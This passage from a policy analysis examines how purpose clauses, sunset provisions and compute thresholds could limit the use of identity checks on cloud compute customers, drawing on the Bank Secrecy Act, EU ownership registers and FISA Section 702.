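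| Governments create a body that reviews each other's compute checks | Raises it | New purposes could spread between countries as FATF's did |
| BIS leaves the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP for years while chips improve | Raises it for who must comply, but not for purposes | More customers would cross the threshold |
| BIS limits who may see the records when it revises the 2026 rule | Lowers it | Other agencies would need a fresh decision to use them |
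| A serious AI-assisted attack passes without new uses for the checks | Lowers it | The limits would have held in a crisis, as the limits on gun records largely did in 2001 |
| A provider or official refuses an improper request and the refusal stands | Lowers it | Somebody would be defending the limits, as Ashcroft did |

The earliest evidence may come from the 2026 rule, since its comment period closes on 19 January 2027. How the files are used will be much harder to observe. The public learned about problems in ATF's data systems from an official audit, and about the FBI's alerts from documents released by mistake. If nobody audits how compute customers' files are used, a lack of reported misuse should hardly lower the estimate.

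## Would a narrow purpose clause hold?

American gun checks stayed narrow partly because Congress banned certain uses of the records by law. A law on compute checks could include a similar limit, called a purpose clause, that sets out what officials and companies may use the checks and records for. Experience with banks and company registers suggests that a well-written clause would stop most requests from agencies and private parties. It would protect much less against legislators who change their minds, unless a court can overrule them.

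### The parts of a purpose clause

Many laws begin with a declaration of their aims. Judges may use it to interpret the rest of the law, but it forbids nothing. A clause that limits the use of customer records needs four parts, each of which gives a customer such as Calder Speech, the invented Dublin dictation firm, a different protection.

- A closed list of harms. The law names the harms that justify the checks and ends the list there. If the list is open, officials can add copyright infringement by interpretation, and Calder may have to prove that it holds licences for its recordings.
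- A ban on secondary use, meaning any use of a record for something other than the reason for collecting it. The list explains why Calder's provider holds its directors' home addresses. Without a ban, a tax office could still ask for them.
- A rule on sharing between agencies. Without it, BIS could obtain Calder's file for a listed reason and pass it to an agency that is free to use it for anything.
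- A remedy for the customer. Calder has to find out that somebody misused its file, and it needs a way to respond, such as a lawsuit. Otherwise the people with the best reason to enforce the clause won't know when officials have broken it.

### How Congress rewrote the Bank Secrecy Act's purposes

Congress enacted the Bank Secrecy Act on 26 October 1970. According to the Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act*, Congress restated the reporting part in 1982 as sections 5311 to 5322 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code. Section 5311 states the purpose.

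The original declaration was already broad. It aimed to require reports and records with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". This set a standard for usefulness without restricting which crimes the records could concern, so American bank records were never only for drug cases.

The USA PATRIOT Act added 16 words about intelligence work against international terrorism to the Bank Secrecy Act's purpose clause on 26 October 2001, 31 years after the Bank Secrecy Act became law and 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The full clause is in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2014). Under a note in the U.S. Code (2011), the change applied to reports and records from before that date as well as after it. The new purpose therefore covered, for example, a report filed in 1995, when neither the bank nor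 its customer could have known that intelligence analysts might use it.

Congress replaced the sentence in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The current U.S. Code lists five purposes.

| | Until October 2001 | October 2001 to December 2020 | Since January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | Criminal, tax and regulatory | The same | The same, plus "risk assessments" |
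| Intelligence work | Not mentioned | To protect against "international terrorism" | To protect against "terrorism" |
| Sharing information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A purpose in itself, among banks, their regulators, the Treasury and law enforcement |
| Other purposes | None | None | Preventing laundering and terrorist financing; tracking criminal money; assessing risks, including tax evasion and fraud |
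| Length | 32 words | 48 words | About 170 words |

Congress extended the intelligence purpose to terrorism inside the United States by dropping the word "international". It also made information sharing an aim of the law, whereas a narrow purpose clause would restrict sharing.

Congress made both changes openly, so they were extensions, not function creep in Koops's sense. They are also weak evidence about strict clauses, because section 5311 never barred any use of the records. But they show that a legislature can quickly rewrite its own statement of purpose after an attack and apply the new wording to old files.

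The 2020 act also requires the attorney general to report every year on how much banks' reports contribute to arrests, charges and convictions. Those figures would help show whether the records meet the usefulness test Congress set half a century earlier. The Treasury may use the figures to improve its feedback to banks and for "any other purpose the Secretary determines is appropriate". That phrase covers only statistics, but adding it to a purpose clause for customer files would remove the clause's limits.

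### Wording that was loose from the start

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for checks on cloud customers was loose in all four parts. BIS defined an AI model of concern as one that could help with hacking, "including but not limited to" seven listed activities. A model could qualify if it meets the technical conditions in President Biden's executive order or "otherwise has technical parameters of concern". Officials could have added activities and models without amending the rule. FATF's phrase "other related threats" left similar room.

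The drafters also weakened the rule on who could see the records by changing one word. In BIS's summary of President Trump's 2021 order, outsiders' access had to be consistent with the order *and* allowed by law, but the proposed rule replaced "and" with "or". The change may have been accidental, but an agency with a subpoena would no longer have had to show that its request fitted the order's purpose.

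Providers could also share threat information with each other and with industry groups despite the limits on access. BIS asked for comments on whether providers should report warning signs about customers to "another relevant department or agency", which it did not name.

A brief remedy provision required providers to plan for "redress" for customers whose identity they could not verify or whose information "may have been compromised". That would help a Calder director whose passport the provider wrongly rejected, but it would probably not help if the provider lawfully gave Calder's file to a tax office, because the file would not have been compromised.

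### When another law opens the records

Legislators can let new users see the records without changing the purpose clause, as the European Union did in 2016. Its 2015 anti-laundering directive states that it aims to prevent the use of the financial system for money laundering and terrorist financing. In April 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, embarrassed governments across Europe. In July the European Commission responded with several proposed tax measures, as MaltaToday's *Tax authorities to gain access to beneficial ownership information* recounts.

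One of them became *Council Directive (EU) 2016/2258*, adopted on 6 December 2016. It is three pages long and adds one paragraph to a separate directive on co-operation between tax authorities. Under that paragraph, member states must give tax authorities access to the customer checks, stored records and ownership information that the anti-laundering directive requires. The rule has applied since 1 January 2018.

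The Council sensibly argued that tax inspectors could not check banks' reporting without seeing the banks' anti-laundering files. Banks had to report foreign residents' accounts to the tax authorities, including accounts held through shell companies, and they relied on those files to work out who owned the companies. But the Council also wanted inspectors to "combat tax evasion and fraud more effectively", which goes well beyond checking banks.

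Kramer Freight, the invented Rotterdam shipping agent, gave its bank the names of the family members who own it because the bank had to guard against money laundering. Since 2018, Dutch tax inspectors have been able to consult that information when helping another EU country with a tax case. Kramer didn't fill in a new form, and the purpose stated in the anti-laundering directive hasn't changed.

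The procedure was open, but elected representatives had a smaller part in it than in 2015. The European Parliament had adopted the 2015 directive jointly with the Council, whereas on tax the Council decides alone. Parliament only gave an opinion, two weeks before the Council adopted the text. Member states must provide for the access by law, but under the directive this does not necessarily require an act of parliament. A ban on secondary use in the 2015 directive would not have prevented any of this. The Council could have overridden the ban in the same paragraph, though it would have had to say so and explain why.

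### A purpose that judges enforced

The 2015 directive also required member states to keep registers of companies' beneficial owners. According to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), members of the public could consult a register only if they showed a "legitimate interest". In 2018 the EU opened the registers to everyone.

Two cases from Luxembourg tested the change. In one, a property company wanted to hide the details of its owner, known in court as WM, who often travelled to unstable countries and feared kidnapping. In the other, a company called Sovim argued that public access breached its owner's right to privacy. On 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down public access. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), a press release, summarises the reasoning:

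1. Public access is a serious interference with private life, because an unlimited number of people can learn about someone's finances, keep the information and spread it.
2. Preventing money laundering and terrorist financing is important enough to justify even a serious interference, and public access can help to achieve it.
3. Public access is nevertheless not strictly necessary. The earlier rule already admitted people with a legitimate interest, and opening the registers to everyone else did not bring enough extra benefit to make up for the extra harm.
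4. The Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define. The Court answered that this was no reason to let everybody in.

The Court also objected that the directive did not define clearly enough which details states could publish. Zigo (2023), in *CJEU*, traces the problem to the words "at least", which let states publish more than the directive listed. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the interference was only moderate and would have kept public access, but also wanted to remove "at least". Judges who took that view would probably object to "including but not limited to" in a European law on compute records.

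The stated purpose affected the result in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022). The Council had also defended public access to the ownership registers on grounds of transparency, but the Court refused to count this as a justification because the principle of transparency mainly concerns public bodies. The opening of the judgment quotes a passage in which the legislators call greater confidence in financial markets "a positive side effect and not the purpose" of the registers. The judges could therefore measure public access against one declared aim, the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. They also noted that people might look up an owner for reasons unrelated to that aim.

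The purpose clause would not have been enough without the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above directives and requires that personal data be processed "for specified purposes". Congress faces no general rule of that kind, and foreign customers abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The ruling also protected owners only from strangers and did not restrict tax authorities' access, whereas compute customers have more to fear from agencies. The same court later let a copyright agency identify internet subscribers under certain conditions.

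### What legislators did next

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their online registers to the public within 48 hours of the ruling, according to Ropes & Gray's *CJEU Strikes Down Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers*. PayTechLaw reports that Belgium, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Malta and Austria also suspended access.

After the ruling, the registers became harder to use against corruption. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* found a year later that journalists and civil society groups in 13 of the 27 member states either had no access or had to meet requirements that were often complex. Transparency International campaigns for open registers, but it gives good examples of their usefulness. They had helped reveal a former Czech prime minister's conflicts of interest and the assets of Russians under sanctions. The Court had said that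 journalists and campaigners should have access, so governments that closed their registers before setting up a way to apply were partly to blame.

Directive 2024/1640 restored the narrower rule in EU law. It requires authorities to presume that journalists, campaigners and academics have a legitimate interest if their work concerns money laundering or the crimes behind it. They get general access and do not have to justify each search, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Member states had until July 2026 to apply these rules. Luxembourg changed its law in January 2025. Estonia restricted its register on 10 July 2026, according to the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*.

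The dispute has since moved to the wording of the new rule. On 29 May 2026 a Luxembourg court asked the Court of Justice when an owner may stay hidden even from people who have a legitimate interest. Among other things, it asked whether belonging to a vulnerable group is enough, or whether the owner must prove a specific danger. Chambers' *Act II before the CJEU* (2026), written by lawyers acting in the case, criticizes both the directive and Luxembourg's law for not defining "legitimate interest". Still, legislators worked within the limit that the judges had set. In American banking, by contrast, no court forced Congress to defend a new purpose.

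### A model clause for compute checks

A legislature that wanted compute checks only for catastrophic risk could adopt something like this:

1. Officials and providers may use the checks, and the records made for them, only to prevent, investigate or prosecute:
   - the use of an AI model to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill at least 50 people;
   - a cyberattack that uses an AI model and causes, or is likely to cause, at least 50 deaths or $500 million of damage;
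   - harm on the same scale, actual or likely, from an AI model that its operators cannot control.
2. Nobody may use, demand or disclose the records for any other purpose, even if another law would allow it. A later law changes this rule only if it names this section, and only for records made after the change.
3. An agency may see a customer's records only if a judge finds specific facts linking that customer to a listed harm. It needs the judge's permission to pass them to another agency, which must obey the same limits.
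4. The agency must tell the customer within a year, unless the judge allows a delay to protect an investigation. A customer of any nationality may sue over a breach, recover at least $10,000 and have the records destroyed. Courts may not accept misused records as evidence.

The $500 million figure comes from California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. The figure of 50 deaths is a drafting choice, and another legislature could reasonably pick a different number.

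The clause has to be in a statute. BIS could not put all of it in a regulation, because an agency cannot cancel powers that Congress has given to others, such as a copyright owner's right to a subpoena. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later law could override even the requirement that it name the section. But that requirement would give judges a reason not to read a general tax or policing law as opening the files.

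### Four requests for a customer's file

Suppose providers must check everyone who rents a server. If they instead had to check only those above a high compute threshold, they would probably have no file on any of the customers described below.

Police might be looking for a ransomware gang that has locked a hospital group's computers and demanded $4 million. They know which server the gang rented and want the customer's verified identity. Under the clause, a judge should refuse unless the police can show that dozens of patients are likely to die or that the damage will be enormous. The clause covers only records made for the checks, so the police can still demand what the provider would have kept anyway, such as an email address and a card number.

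If the gang had broken into a power company's control systems, the judge should grant the request. Cases in between will be hard to judge. When criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers in 2021, nobody could have known in the first hours how much the shutdown would cost. The words "likely to cause" let police act before the damage is done, but they also let police describe an ordinary case by its worst possible outcome. Of the four requests, this one would most often be wrongly granted, because serious and ordinary attacks begin in the same way. Requiring that the attacker used an AI model would exclude fewer cases as such attacks become common.

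A piracy case is much easier. If a film studio obtains a subpoena from a court clerk and asks a hosting company who runs a streaming site, the host must refuse to hand over the checked identity, because copyright is not on the list and the ban applies even where another law allows access. Under the 2024 proposal, the studio would have received the identity. Losses far above $500 million would not change the result, because the harm must also be of a listed kind.

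The clause also stops a request about a foreign influence campaign, where refusal does more harm. Suppose the Justice Department reasonably suspects that a foreign intelligence service is running thousands of fake accounts from rented chips before an election. The customer file might help, but the clause leaves out propaganda because any wording that covered it would also support requests about publishers like Linden Post, the invented site run by Belarusian journalists in exile. Investigators would have to rely on other powers, as they did when they seized two Russian-linked domain names in 2024.

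If the same intelligence service were also using AI to plan an attack on the power grid, a judge could release its file for the investigation of that attack, but prosecutors could not use the file in a case about the fake accounts. That limit would be hard to enforce outside a courtroom, since an analyst who had read the file would still know what was in it.

The domestic protest group is Hollis Creek Neighbours, an invented campaign against a new data centre in Ohio. Some of its members have blocked the road to the site's substation. The police ask who rents the group's web server and cite a threat to critical infrastructure. The judge should refuse, because a blocked road involves no AI model and is unlikely to kill 50 people. If specific facts showed that the person renting the server was planning an AI-assisted attack on the grid, the judge could release that person's file, but not a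 list of the group's supporters.

With a purpose like the one in section 5311, the police would have a much better argument, because blocking the road may be an offence and the record would be useful in a criminal investigation. But the model clause would not help if an official phoned the host and the host dropped the group without handing over any records. The group would then have to rely on the First Amendment and prove that the official had coerced the host.

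The clause would also forbid the main use of American compute checks today. BIS could not use records made under it to find out whether a Chinese company was renting chips in breach of the November 2026 export rule. Congress could add export control to the list, but the new entry would cover customers because of who owns them, whether or not they posed a threat. A separate set of records for export control, with its own clause, would be safer. It would cost companies more, and BIS could not search both sets at once.

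### What if the list misses a new danger?

A closed list covers only the catastrophes its drafters thought of. If Congress had written one in January 2021, when the only stated reason for the checks was hacking, the list would have left out AI models that help make pathogens or escape human control. California's vetoed bill dealt with this by adding "other" harms of similar gravity. That is better than "including but not limited to" because it at least requires a disaster of a certain size. But officials would make the initial decision about what counts as similar, and they might do so in a confidential request that nobody outside the agency could challenge.

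A legislature can also add a danger by amending the law, and it need not take long. Congress and FATF both added terrorism to their rules within two months of the September 2001 attacks. A dangerous model or a pathogen could spread faster than that, so the law would need an emergency procedure as well:

- The head of the responsible agency publishes an order that names the new harm, gives the evidence and explains why existing powers are not enough.
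- The harm must be on the same scale as those already listed.
- The order takes effect at once but ends after 90 days unless the legislature votes to keep it.

Commerce's 2024 proposal put a time limit on barring foreign customers, but the Secretary could have extended a ban alone. Requiring legislators to vote on an extension would be a stronger limit, because somebody outside the agency would have to agree that the danger is real.

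Under the model clause, a new purpose applies only to records made after the change, which prevents Congress from opening existing records to new uses, as it did with bank records in 2001. But if somebody trained a dangerous model last year, the file that investigators need already exists. The emergency order could therefore cover older records if a judge approves each request and the request names the customer. If the legislature then votes the order down, the agencies should have to destroy the files they obtained under it.

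## Would a sunset hold?

A sunset is a date on which a legal power ends unless legislators renew it. Since 2001 the US Congress has set such dates for its most disputed surveillance powers. It has usually renewed them, often in a hurry, and in 2024 it used a renewal to extend one of them to more companies, apparently including cloud data centres.

### How a sunset moves the burden

A sunset shifts the burden of winning a vote from the people who want to end a power to the people who want to keep it. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) shows how much this matters in Washington.

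Suppose Congress gave the Commerce Department a permanent power to make cloud companies check their customers, and later wanted to repeal it. The president would probably veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the power had a sunset, its opponents would only have to stop the renewal. Half of the House could do that, and so could 41 senators, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Congress could also renew the power in a narrower form, and the president would have to accept the new limits or lose the power.

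Lauenroth argues that a time limit is stronger than a limit on purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised military force against those who had carried out or aided them. Members thought the wording was narrow enough and set no expiry date. Presidents have since cited the authorisation nearly 40 times, including for the war on the Islamic State, which most legal scholars thought it did not cover. But American courts mostly decline to review military decisions, so nobody enforced the wording. A purpose clause for customer files would be more likely to hold if a judge had to approve each request.

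### The emergency behind the cloud checks

President Trump's 2021 order for identity checks on cloud customers depends on a national emergency that expires each year unless renewed. President Obama declared the emergency, which concerned foreign hackers, on 1 April 2015 (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, 2021). Under the National Emergencies Act, quoted in congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026), an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice and sends it to Congress, which does not have to vote on it.

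Obama, Trump and Biden have renewed this emergency every year, and the notice of 24 March 2026 was the eleventh. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, justifies another year on the grounds that foreign hacking continues "to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat". The notice doesn't describe how officials had used the powers or what they had achieved.

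Between renewals, presidents found new uses for the emergency. Obama first used it to freeze hackers' assets, and in December 2016 extended it to people who tamper with elections. Trump added the customer checks in 2021. Biden added the reports on AI training in 2023, which Trump later revoked. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that too, as Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted to end the emergency at the Mexican border.

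Presidents have also declared emergencies to get around a sunset. The Export Administration Act, then the main law behind American export controls, expired in August 2001. President Bush declared an emergency to keep the rules in force, and presidents renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The expiry changed very little for exporters during those 17 years. BIS's November 2026 rule on compute is based on the 2018 law, which has no sunset.

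### Section 215 and customer records

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act closely parallels a power over compute customers' files. It let the FBI get secret court orders for business records, including those about customers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

Congress set Section 215 and other powers to expire on 31 December 2005. *The Virtue of Sunsets?* (Lynch, 2017) describes the renewals. After two short extensions, Congress made all but three of the powers permanent in 2006. It renewed the remaining three, including Section 215, in 2010 and 2011. The 2011 renewal was part of a small-business bill that passed the House about four hours before the deadline. Because Obama was abroad, he had it signed by machine.

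The three powers expired in 2015 after ten days of filibusters and failed votes in the Senate. Two days later Congress revived them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Lynch, a former House lawyer who worked on these bills, dislikes sunsets because they take up legislators' time and can force agencies to shut programmes down. But Lynch thinks the phone records programme might have survived without this sunset.

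That is good evidence that a sunset can narrow a power, but this one did so only after the public knew how the power was being used. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while the NSA was collecting the same records, and the public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013.

The three powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The Senate scheduled a vote on a renewal bill for 14 May, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, but Congress never completed the renewal. The FBI could still use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the lapse, and for offences committed before it. Some investigations, such as those into foreign intelligence services, run for many years.

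### How a renewal reached data centres

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves their procedures once a year, so the agencies do not need a court order for each target. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and has included a new sunset in every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

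The April 2024 renewal added limits and new uses. FBI staff now generally need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search the collected messages for information about an American, and they may not search solely for evidence of a crime, with some exceptions. Agencies may no longer collect messages that only mention a target. A 2026 fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats lists "50-plus reforms" that protect Americans. But the renewal also let agencies collect information on the international drug trade and search the collected messages to vet foreigners travelling to the United States.

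It also changed which companies must help. The old definition ended with any other "communication provider" that had access to communications. The new one adds any other "service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to send or store communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and places that serve food. ZwillGen, a law firm, concluded that the definition still covered data centres and commercial landlords.

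The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, cites a New York Times report that the surveillance court had found cloud data centres to be outside the old definition. According to the institute, the government chose broad words instead of adding data centres by name because it wanted to hide which kind of company was involved. In a statement in the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" that filled a gap in intelligence. Its chairman, Mark Warner, admitted that the provision "could have been drafted better" but urged senators to pass the bill. They passed it just after the old law expired.

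Warner promised to fix the definition. Congress later narrowed it, but the details are classified, according to Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec. 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*. A small hosting company therefore can't tell from the published law whether it is covered.

Linden Post, the invented site run by Belarusian journalists in exile, shows what the change could mean for a cloud customer. American agencies could target the journalists because they are foreigners abroad and may have sources in the Belarusian government, and the data centre might then have to help collect messages stored on its machines. The journalists never proved their identity under any compute rule, and the legislators who voted to renew a surveillance law were not voting on cloud customers.

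The limits also seem to have reduced the FBI's searches for Americans' data. The FBI's own count fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had adopted its approval procedures before Congress wrote them into law, perhaps because the sunset was approaching. Goitein (2026) warned in testimony published by the Brennan Center that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

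### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and then on the 18-month renewal Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (ABC News), but it faced trouble in the Senate. The next day Congress extended the law for another 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026).

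Then Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political loyalist, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support for an extension collapsed. The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law lapsed the following night. Legislators had argued for years about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, but the final obstacle was the dispute over Pulte's appointment.

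Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders and instructions to companies remain in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year's collection in March 2026, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target, and they had 349,823 targets in 2025.

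Officials and legislators are already looking for ways round the lapse of Section 702. Six days before it, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. In November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) found senior Democrats pushing for renewal before the new Congress, in which their party will control both houses. Wyden, the Democratic senator who has led the opposition, wants a warrant requirement first. By 18 November nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

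A warrant requirement would protect Americans only. Linden Post's journalists would be as exposed after that reform as before it.

### How often does a sunset end a power?

Nobody seems to have counted how often sunset clauses in security laws end in a lapse, a narrower law or a wider one. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) write that sunset clauses have "rarely been the subject of serious study". A rough count is possible for the best-known American surveillance powers, leaving out stopgaps of a few months or less.

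| Expiry date | Power | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Temporary powers in the USA PATRIOT Act | Made all but three permanent |
| February 2008 | Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702 | Let it lapse, then passed Section 702 in July |
| February 2010 | Section 215 and two other powers | Renewed them unchanged |
| 2011 | The same three | Renewed them unchanged |
| End of 2012 | Section 702 | Renewed it unchanged |
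| Mid-2015 | Section 215 and the two others | Renewed them two days late, with new limits |
| End of 2017 | Section 702 | Renewed it in January 2018, with limits on FBI searches |
| March 2020 | Section 215 and the two others | Let them lapse, except for older cases |
| April 2024 | Section 702 | Renewed it with new limits and new uses |
| June 2026 | Section 702 | Let it lapse, with existing court orders still in force |

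In four of the ten cases, Congress renewed the powers unchanged or made most of them permanent. In three it added limits, though in one of those it also allowed new uses. In the other three it let the powers lapse. Congress replaced one of those lapsed laws within five months and may yet reverse the 2026 lapse. Only the 2020 lapse has lasted, and it did not affect older investigations.

These powers were unusually controversial, so the count probably overstates what a sunset achieves. British ministers can restrict the movements and contacts of suspected terrorists under a 2011 law that needs renewing every five years. A House of Commons committee debated the first renewal in 2016 for 32 minutes, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. The full House then approved it without a debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

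Australia's experience was worse. In 2003 its parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, question people under compulsion and detain them for up to seven days. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, write that the opposition accepted the law only because it would expire after three years. A parliamentary committee recommended renewing it for five years, but in 2006 parliament renewed it for ten. An independent reviewer later proposed nine changes to the questioning power, and parliament adopted three, only one of which restrained ASIO. ASIO still had the power to detain people in 2016, though it had never asked to use it.

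Blackbourn and McGarrity conclude that the sunset served mainly to make a harsh law easier to pass. Lauenroth thinks such critics mistake correlation for cause, since legislators add sunsets to laws that are already controversial. That reply is weaker in the Australian case, because the opposition leader publicly described the three years as a "test run". Legislators who would reject permanent checks on compute customers might also accept temporary ones and then find them hard to remove.

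### What a sunset for compute checks would need

A term of about three years would suit compute. If training compute doubled every six to 12 months, the pace Egan and Heim reported, it would grow between 8 and 64 times in three years and between about 1,000 and a million times in ten, so a ten-year term would leave the compute threshold badly out of date. A one-year term would expire before officials had much to report, and legislators might get used to passing extensions without reading them.

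For a sunset to hold, legislators would have to renew the checks by a recorded vote. The 2024 proposal let the Secretary of Commerce extend a ban on a customer by publishing a reason. The cyber emergency has been renewed eleven times, which suggests that a secretary would often find a reason to extend a ban. The law should also say that no emergency order may replace checks that have lapsed. A later Congress could repeal that provision, but a president could not simply ignore it, and judges could enforce it.

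Before the vote, officials should have to publish a report on how they used the records, including how many customers were on file, how many requests each agency made, how many requests judges refused, and how many customers lost service because of a check. Both sides in the Section 702 dispute could draw on the annual counts of FBI searches, whereas British legislators have complained of having too little information.

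Reports on results can also encourage wider use of the checks. When a check against catastrophe works, nothing happens, so there is little to report. An official who has to justify the system after three quiet years could point to fraudsters and small-time hackers caught with the same files, and would have a reason to go looking for them. The reports should therefore measure how well the checks serve their stated purpose, for example by counting the very large training runs that providers identified correctly and the false identities they found. The reports should list any other use as a possible breach.

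Each purpose also needs its own expiry date. In 2024, senators who wanted to keep Section 702 had to accept a new, wider definition of a service provider or let the whole power lapse. A House bill listed on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor would give that definition a separate sunset, and a Senate bill on GovInfo would repeal it while extending Section 702 for four years. If checks against hacking and checks against catastrophic harm expired in different years, supporters of one could not make its renewal a condition of renewing the other, though Congress could still put both into a defence bill.

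Finally, providers and agencies should have to delete records once the purpose for collecting them expires. Suppose checks on cloud customers begin on 1 July 2027 and the part aimed at hacking expires on 30 June 2030. Calder Speech, the invented Dublin dictation firm with 200 rented chips, had to be checked only because of that part. If Congress doesn't renew it, Calder's provider should have 90 days, until 28 September 2030, to delete the directors' identity documents and the log of where they signed in. Agencies should delete their copies too. The exception for older cases should cover only files that a judge has already released for a named investigation, which is much narrower than the exception that kept Section 215 in use after 2020.

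A sunset would also put useful checks at risk. Cloud companies that dislike the cost would need only 41 senators to block their renewal, and the Section 702 renewal failed over the choice of Bill Pulte, which had little to do with surveillance law. Congress could reduce that risk by making the checks on the very largest customers permanent, with a strict purpose clause, and putting an expiry date on everything else. The permanent checks would cover so few customers that the files would be of little use for other purposes, as long as somebody keeps raising the threshold.

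## Which other design choices limit the use of the checks, and what do they cost in safety?

Purpose clauses and sunsets work only if officials obey them or courts enforce them. Other design choices limit which customers are on file, what the files contain and who holds them, so an official who ignores the law finds less to misuse. Most of them also hide information from a regulator looking for a dangerous model.

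### A high compute threshold

A high threshold keeps most hackers, pirates and propagandists out of the records, because they use far less compute than the developer of a leading AI model.

In December 2023, two months after publishing their proposal for customer checks, the same two researchers worked out for BIS what a training run of 10^26 operations involves. According to Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a developer would need at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, if the chips reached 40% of their rated speed:

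48,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $350 million. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for the activities other agencies might want to police, but rough, generous assumptions are enough for a comparison.

| Activity | Assumption | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted intrusion campaign | Eight H100s at full speed for 30 days | 2 × 10^22 | 1 in 4,800 |
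| Pirate streaming site | Ten ordinary servers, each performing 10^13 operations a second for a year | 3 × 10^21 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Text propaganda | A million 200-word posts from a model with 70 billion parameters | 4 × 10^19 | 1 in 2.6 million |

The propagandist would have to write more than 300 posts for every person on Earth to reach the threshold. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 export rule is much lower but would also exclude all three.

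A threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, would catch Calder Speech, the invented Dublin dictation firm with 200 rented chips, within a week, but the intruders would have reached only a fifth of it after a month. Officials who wanted records on the hackers and pirates would therefore have to check most ordinary AI companies first or abandon the threshold, and either change would be hard to present as a technical update.

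A threshold does not stop investigators from using the checks for purposes that depend on who the customer is. Even if the threshold is high, sanctions, export control and tax investigators can use the files on the largest customers, because those customers have owners, directors and tax affairs.

The law also has to set the period over which a provider counts a customer's operations. If the count never restarts, the intruders' server would pass 10^23 after 145 days. If it restarts every 90 days, a developer with 10,000 chips could complete a 116-day run of 10^26 operations without reaching the threshold. Counting over a year avoids that problem, and a customer would then reach 10^26 only with the equivalent of about 3,200 H100s running at full speed all year.

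Heim and Egan's comment also proposes steps that could begin to extend monitoring below the threshold. They asked BIS to collect figures every six months on how much compute customers in each region were renting below it, as totals that would not name anyone. They also wanted providers to tell each other about customers approaching the threshold, in case a developer was splitting a large run among several clouds. Sharing those lists would amount to a second, lower threshold, although Heim and Egan suggested a technique that shows providers only the customers they have in common.

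### Usage figures instead of judgements

A file that records only who rented which chips, and for how long, is of little use to a copyright owner or a censor. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in a Harvard law journal, Lu (2025) argues that the US Constitution would help to limit what such files contain. On Lu's account, the government can probably demand objective figures, such as the processing power a customer used, but would have more trouble demanding judgements about what the customer is doing or access to the customer's data.

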